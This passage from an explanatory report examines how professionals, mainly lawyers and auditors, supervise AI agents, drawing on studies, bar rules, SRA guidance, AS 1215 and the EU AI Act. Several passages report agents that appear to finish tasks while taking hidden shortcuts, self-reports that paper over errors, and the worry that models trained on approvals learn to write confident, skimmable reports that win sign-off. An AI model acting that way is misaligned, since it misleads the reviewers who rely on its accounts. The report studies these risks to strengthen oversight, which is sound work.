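All four differences were statistically significant, a much clearer result than the Microsoft and HANSEL experiments produced. This is probably because people had to say what the agent had done, which a screen can show them, whereas participants in the earlier experiments had to work out whether an answer was right. AgentTrace would probably help the partner find the email, but it wouldn't help much with the date, because even with a perfect record of the agent's actions, she would still have to decide which event started the six years.

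The test also favored AgentTrace. The questions closely matched its views. For example, participants had to say whether the agent had left lasting changes, and one panel listed them. Everyone saw the same runs with both interfaces, so they already knew a good deal about the runs the second time, although the researchers varied the order. Peng and Li report how many risky actions people found but not how many harmless ones they flagged. A working version would also have to detect every change reliably, which the mock-up did not have to do.

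### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Scientists, like lawyers, have to justify how they reached a result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis, calculating a statistic or drawing a plot. The team wants to know whether an agent can do the work in a way that scientists would accept. They examine the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterward rather than watching them live.

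Sometimes the agent seemed to have finished the task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh distinguish between a method, which a profession has agreed on and can defend, and the steps an agent happens to take. Those steps may produce a correct result without being an acceptable method. They also point out that a phrase like "removed outliers" can leave out a series of judgments about which measurements were errors. The phrase "reviewed the authorities" in a legal note can leave out just as much.

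The biologists resemble the partner more than most people in these studies do, because they know the subject and judge the method as well as the answer. But they work alongside computer scientists, and their purpose is to test agents. They can design a task, decide in advance what counts as good work and run it many times, while a partner has one file and perhaps ten minutes. The fieldwork shows that experts with time to investigate can find a bad method behind a result that looks finished, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss one.

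Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Chen and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Passi and Singh therefore argue that employers should be responsible for giving reviewers enough time, training and authority, and developers for making agents' work easier to inspect.

### Whether delegation erodes the skill to review

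The partner can spot the wrong date because she has worked out many limitation periods herself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually takes such skills away. Someone who delegates a task practises it less, so her knowledge fades, she relies more on quick checks, and she approves more mistakes. If AI companies treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next model, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports that win approval.

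The argument builds on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails.

There is decent evidence that losing subject knowledge would make people worse reviewers, such as the gap between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The evidence that supervising agents causes people to lose that knowledge is much weaker:

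- A study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies is the closest to a test of professional skill. It was observational, so something other than the AI may have affected the doctors, and they were examining patients with an AI's help, not reviewing an agent's finished work.
- A study of people writing essays with a language model found reduced brain connectivity. This is a long way from showing that they became worse at judging an essay.
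- A review of research on students concerns people who are still learning, not experts who might forget.
- Catalan and colleagues saw attention fall within a single task. They didn't measure whether anyone's ability declined over time.
- Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it. That is unfamiliarity with a piece of work, and it would be just as true of a colleague's code.

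Mitchell and colleagues also cite blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post describing a loss of focus or skill. These accounts are a reason to investigate, but people who feel that AI has dulled them are more likely to write about it than people who have noticed no change. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and the laboratory study, so agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than if they came from separate groups.

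They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine waits while the user evaluates its results, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did improve within a single session.

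Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can make up for a tired reviewer or an employer who rewards speed. Their proposals include regular work without AI, rotating reviewers between tasks, planting known errors, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They accept that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance.

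The long-term claim is plausible, and a large firm could test it. The firm could have lawyers review files with planted errors unaided, let some of them delegate that kind of work to agents for a year, and then test everyone again. None of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from a study like this.

Trainees may be a more urgent concern than partners. A partner who has calculated limitation periods for twenty years will probably still recognise an invoice date after a year of delegating. A trainee who has only approved an agent's calculations may never learn to look for the delivery note, yet the firm may want that trainee to supervise the agents in ten years.

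## What professional rules and court cases ask of supervisors

A partner who approves an agent's note is responsible for it, whether or not she could understand the log. Few of the rules that bind her mention agents. Regulators have mostly applied the duties that already cover junior staff and outside services, so supervisors have to work out what those duties require when an agent does the work.

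### US lawyers and "reasonable efforts"

Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually based on models from the American Bar Association (ABA). Under the ABA's *Rule 5.3* (2022), a lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. Partners must make similar efforts to put suitable firm-wide measures in place.

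A supervisor is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct itself only if she ordered it, ratified it knowing what it was, or learned of it in time to avoid or limit the harm and took no reasonable action. An approval request that shows an email's recipient and contents gives her that knowledge in time to act. A log she never opens may not, but she still has to make reasonable efforts to supervise, so leaving it unopened does not protect her.

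The rule concerns the conduct of a "person", and an AI agent isn't one. The ABA partly anticipated this in 2012, when, as Meyers and Adler recount, it changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" and expanded the comments to cover services that rely on technology. The comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* give online storage of client information as an example. How much a lawyer must do about an outside service depends on factors such as the nature of the work, the arrangements for confidentiality, and the provider's experience and reputation.

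An Oregon ethics opinion on agents that handle client intake takes the same approach. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion has the lawyer supervise the company that provides the agent, and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant. This works well for confidentiality, which a contract can cover, and it gives a firm a good reason to ask a vendor what its agent logs. It helps less with a single file, because a partner who chooses a reputable vendor can still receive a note with the wrong date.

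Under Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's main guidance on generative AI (July 2024), managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers should see that people are trained and follow the policies. How much a lawyer must verify an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task, and she may need to check less if her past experience with the tool gives her reasonable grounds to rely on it. People treat trusted colleagues the same way, and nobody has time to check everything. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so past experience with a tool is a weaker reason to check less than it seems.

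### A system of delegated decisions

Meyers and Adler think this framework covers the tool but not the workflow. They argue that the profession built its idea of supervision around people and limited-purpose tools, and that an agent is neither. It has no licence to lose and no judgment to train, yet it acts with some autonomy across a whole piece of work. They say a lawyer now supervises "a system of delegated decisions".

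Meyers is the chief executive of the US law firm Akerman, and Adler runs its AI governance. Akerman's *AI Strategy & Thought Leadership* page summarises an earlier article in which they asked what authority a company has delegated to an agent, and whether the company can prove it. The page also advertises the firm's help with AI risk, so Akerman has some interest in finding the existing rules inadequate.

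Still, the argument fits the limitation agent well. A partner who corrects the date has supervised only one of the agent's three decisions. The others were not to repeat a failed search and to email a colleague. Whether the rule needs to change is less clear. "Reasonable efforts" could already cover a review of all three decisions, but the phrase is loose enough that a partner could believe she has met it by reading the note. The argument seems strongest as an account of what reasonable efforts should now include.

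Some state bars are trying to be more specific. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a proposed opinion under which agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The first two limits are easy to apply. The third is much harder, because an agent can move in and out of legal judgment within seconds, for example when it uses judgment to choose a date and then simply adds six years to it.

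A California State Bar committee has proposed changes that would revise only the comments to the rules of professional conduct, as the Daily Journal points out, although the headline of the California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) calls them a rule. One comment in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would extend a lawyer's duty of candour to the court to include checking that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

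"Every AI output" is also an awkward standard for an agent. A lawyer can comply without looking at anything the agent did along the way if it means only the finished note, but has to redo the work if it means every intermediate result. California's updated practical guidance, issued with the proposals, expressly addresses the challenges of agentic AI. New York has chosen guidelines. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October, and one of the guidelines covers diligence and verification.

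### What a solicitor has to justify

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026) states that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, because AI has no separate legal personality. The notice creates no new rules, but a solicitor who disregards it risks disciplinary action.

Three existing duties matter most for a partner reviewing an agent's note. She must give the client a competent service. If she supervises other people, she must do so effectively and remains accountable for what they do, including when a trainee runs the agent and passes on its work. She must also be able to justify her decisions and actions to show that she has complied with the rules.

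An agent's log can do only part of that last job. It can prove that the agent ran a search, but the partner has to justify relying on the result, so she also needs a record of her own review. A file note would do if it recorded which page she compared with the agent's date and why she thought one database was enough. The SRA deliberately sets standards without prescribing how firms meet them, so the notice doesn't require a firm to keep an agent's log or a partner to read one.

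More detail appears in the SRA's *Effective supervision*, guidance that mostly concerns people. Its short passage on AI calls for human review and professional judgment, but leaves firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice. Much of the rest carries over to agents surprisingly well:

- A check should cover the accuracy of the legal work, but also whether the person followed the firm's policies and documented the key actions. The finished note is enough for the first of these and not for the others.
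- For advisory work, the final product may be the only stage a supervisor needs to see. For more complex work she needs to see enough of how the matter progressed.
- When she reviews a sample, it should include work that nobody asked her to look at. With an agent, that means opening some runs that the software did not flag.
- Some firms list the outgoing communications that staff must always discuss in draft. The same list could determine when an agent has to pause.

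One item, direct discussion, doesn't carry over to agents. Supervision of a person should always include it, and a trainee who has to explain why she counted from 20 April may realise her mistake as she does so. An agent will also reply if the partner asks, but its reply is another self-report, with the same weaknesses.

The guidance also recommends keeping evidence of supervision, such as emails, file notes and time records, though not for every informal conversation about a draft. The SRA also expects solicitors to record their reasons when they design a system for delegating work. For an agent, that could be a page stating what it may do alone, what it must never do and who checks which results. The page would answer Meyers and Adler's question about proof of authority, and software could compare the log with it.

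The SRA notice's other main concern is confidentiality, which applies to the log too because it may hold as much client information as the client file. In a 2026 immigration case that the notice discusses, the Upper Tribunal observed that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places the information in the public domain. A partner who pasted a log into a public chatbot to have it explained could therefore breach confidentiality, and perhaps lose legal privilege, while trying to supervise. Logs therefore have to be translated inside a system with suitable safeguards. The notice also tells firms not to keep client data in AI systems for longer than necessary, which is in tension with keeping full logs in case someone has to justify a decision later.

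### A case about invented authorities

The best-known English case on false citations is *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025). A barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council, citing five cases that did not exist, and the law centre that had instructed her filed it. The solicitor responsible relied on a document that someone else had drafted, much as the partner relies on the agent's note, although he was not the barrister's boss and so did not supervise her in the usual sense.

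He could have found the problem at two points. Before filing the claim, someone could have looked up the cases, which takes a few minutes. Later, the council's lawyers wrote to say that they couldn't find the cases. They had identified the exact defect, so noticing it took no special vigilance, but the law centre dismissed the citations as cosmetic errors in its reply.

The solicitor and the barrister faced an application for wasted costs, an order that makes lawyers pay expenses caused by their own conduct, and the court referred both to their regulators. The barrister denied having used AI, but the judges considered a referral likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court, whatever their origin. They also warned managing partners and heads of chambers that in future cases the court would ask what they had done to prevent false citations. In its notice,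 the SRA extends the warning to anyone who supervises a junior colleague and lets false citations through without adequate review.

The same judgment dealt with a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument. A reviewer who only looked up case names would have missed the errors in the citations to real cases.

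A firm can repeat a mistake with AI even after it knows about the first one. Chambers, a publisher of legal directories, reports that the large law firm Pinsent Masons was criticised for giving references that included some invented by AI, and then for using AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong. The firm has referred itself to the SRA.

### What the counts leave out

Two lawyers keep public lists of such cases, Matthew Lee for the UK and Damien Charlotin for the world. In October 2026, Lee's list had 81 entries and Charlotin's had 2,149, according to an article by Patrick Herald that Rafael Patron cites in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026). Lee's list includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, and both totals are probably too low. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, covering supervision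 and confidentiality as well as false citations.

These figures can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI over the same period. The figures also rise when judges and opposing parties start checking more carefully.

The larger problem is that lists of errors tend to include the ones that are easy to prove, such as invented cases, which a search will fail to find. Patron, who chairs the scientific committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, argues that checking citations catches only the crudest failure. An analysis can cite only genuine cases and still misread the facts, apply the wrong test or leave out the point that would have changed the advice.

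Patron's example is a research note on limitation that a trainee prepares with an AI tool. It cites six authorities, all real and correctly cited. The partner checks them, finds the conclusion convincing and signs. In Patron's view, she has read the conclusion but hasn't tested it. He adds that in a junior's own note, a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph usually shows where the author was unsure, while a note written with AI tends to read as finished throughout. That seems right as a description of how partners review juniors, though he bases it on experience and offers no measurements.

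The limitation agent's error, for example, would never reach a tracker. Suppose its note gives too late a deadline, and the client relies on it and sues too late. The seller pleads that the claim is out of time, and the judge agrees. The judgment records a late claim without mentioning AI. If the agent had instead put the deadline too early, the client might have abandoned a good claim. There would then be no judgment, and the client might never learn that the advice was wrong.

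A fictional case study in the SRA's supervision guidance shows how long such an error can last. Six paralegals at a conveyancing firm advised clients on new leases from a detailed template. When the developer changed its standard terms, the firm didn't update the template. The paralegals hadn't understood that they needed to read the leases too, and the supervising partner neither sampled their work nor investigated the first complaints. More than five years passed before anyone noticed, and the fictional firm was fined £15,000. None of the documents in the case study cites a false authority. An agent that applied an outdated instruction to every file would produce the same result more quickly.

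### Sorting work by the cost of a mistake

A supervisor can't test every analysis from scratch, so Patron would sort AI-assisted tasks by what an error would cost, whatever tool produced them.

| Band | Patron's examples |
|---|---|
| Routine drafts | A covering letter, a first version of a standard clause, a chronology of documents already on the file |
| Middle band, where the tool narrows the field and a person decides what matters | Research summaries, document reviews |
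| Work in which AI has shaped the legal reasoning | A note that decides whether a client sues, a skeleton argument, advice behind a significant decision |

For routine drafts, the supervisor reads the work as she would a junior's and checks it against the file. The limitation note clearly belongs in the top band. Sorting by task is a better guide than sorting by product, because the same agent can write a covering letter and do work that determines the outcome of a claim. It also fits the SRA's approach, in which the level of supervision depends partly on the risk to the client and how much judgment the work requires.

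The weak point is that work moves between bands. Suppose an agent prepares a chronology, which is routine, and enters 20 April 2020 as the date of the breach. A month later, someone uses the chronology to advise on limitation. The most important fact in the advice has then had only the lightest review. Links from claims to their evidence would help, since the later reviewer could trace the date to the chronology and then to the invoice behind it. A firm could also move any date or figure to the top band when a significant decision depends on it.

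There is little evidence on how much review each band needs. None of the experiments described so far had lawyers, accountants or auditors review an agent's log from their own kind of work. The SRA warns of real failures in its notice but cites no measurement of how many errors a conscientious partner would catch.

### An audit record that a stranger can follow

Auditors have a more exact standard for records than lawyers do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the US, and its standard AS 1215 covers audit documentation. The record must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what work the team did, when it did the work and how much, what the results were, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The record must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and on what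 date each did so.

The standard's imagined reader knows auditing and the accounting issues of the client's industry, but not necessarily software. A raw action log would therefore be a poor way to meet the standard, even if it were complete.

Usually it doesn't. Take the earlier example of an agent that reconciles a cash account and opens an old bank statement from the client's folder, and suppose that the work is part of an audit:

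| What the reader must be able to find | What the log has | What someone would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of the work | Calls to open, write and edit files | Its purpose, such as testing whether the cash in the ledger was in the bank at the year end |
| Its timing | The time of every call | The date of the bank statement beside the date of the year end |
| Its extent | The files the agent opened | Which accounts and entries it compared, and how it chose them |
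| Results and evidence | What each tool returned, if the software kept it | The statement itself, the differences found and how the agent resolved them |
| The conclusion | Nothing, or the agent's self-report | The auditor's own conclusion and reasons |
| Who did the work and who reviewed it | An identifier for the agent | The person who set the task, the version of the agent, and the reviewer's name and date |

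The second row would expose the mistake. Audit files are full of phrases like "Agreed the ledger to the bank statement", and that one would be true here. But with the two dates next to each other, any auditor would see that the statement was too old.

AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions. Translations that drop failed attempts and dead ends can leave this information out. If an agent first got a difference of $40,000, then tried another file and got zero, a summary might include only the zero. The first result may have an innocent explanation, but the auditor can't decide that without seeing it.

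Auditors must normally keep their documentation for seven years. Once the file is complete, they can add to it but not delete from it, and anyone who adds something must record the date, their name and the reason. A firm that leaves the log with its vendor would therefore need to know that the vendor keeps it long enough and can't change it without the firm knowing. The auditor doesn't have to file the log as it stands. She could write an ordinary working paper from it, citing the entries and documents behind each statement, and that would probably be the most useful record for a reader with no connection to the audit.

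AS 1215 doesn't cover bookkeeping or tax advice, but its test is useful for any professional. A law firm could give an agent's record to a solicitor who has never seen the file and ask what the agent did and why. If the solicitor can't tell, the supervising partner would struggle to justify her approval a year later, when she has forgotten the details.

### Logging and oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in regulating both the log and the person who supervises, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to choose between job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or help judges research and interpret facts and law. An agent that advises a law firm's clients on limitation periods doesn't count as high-risk just because it deals with law, though the same firm's agent for sifting trainee applications very likely would.

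For systems that do fall within these rules, three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires a system that can record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it operates.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it and stop it. They must also be in a position to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily.
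- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A log that only engineers can read might satisfy Article 12, but it would not be enough for Article 14 if the supervisor had no other way to understand what the system had done. The Act also requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the logs, which is more than most professional rules require.

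This division of duties partly addresses a complaint from Mitchell and colleagues. They argue that industry guidelines and product messages tell users to double-check an agent's work, but users have almost no way to do so, which leaves them with nearly the whole burden of oversight. Articles 14 and 26 put some of that burden on the company that builds the system and some on the employer. The professional rules give a partner no such help. If her firm buys an agent with an unreadable log, she is just as accountable for the note, and her practical remedy is to refuse to use the agent for work she can't check.

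Under the 2024 text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment. A firm with a high-risk system can find the date that binds it in the amended text.
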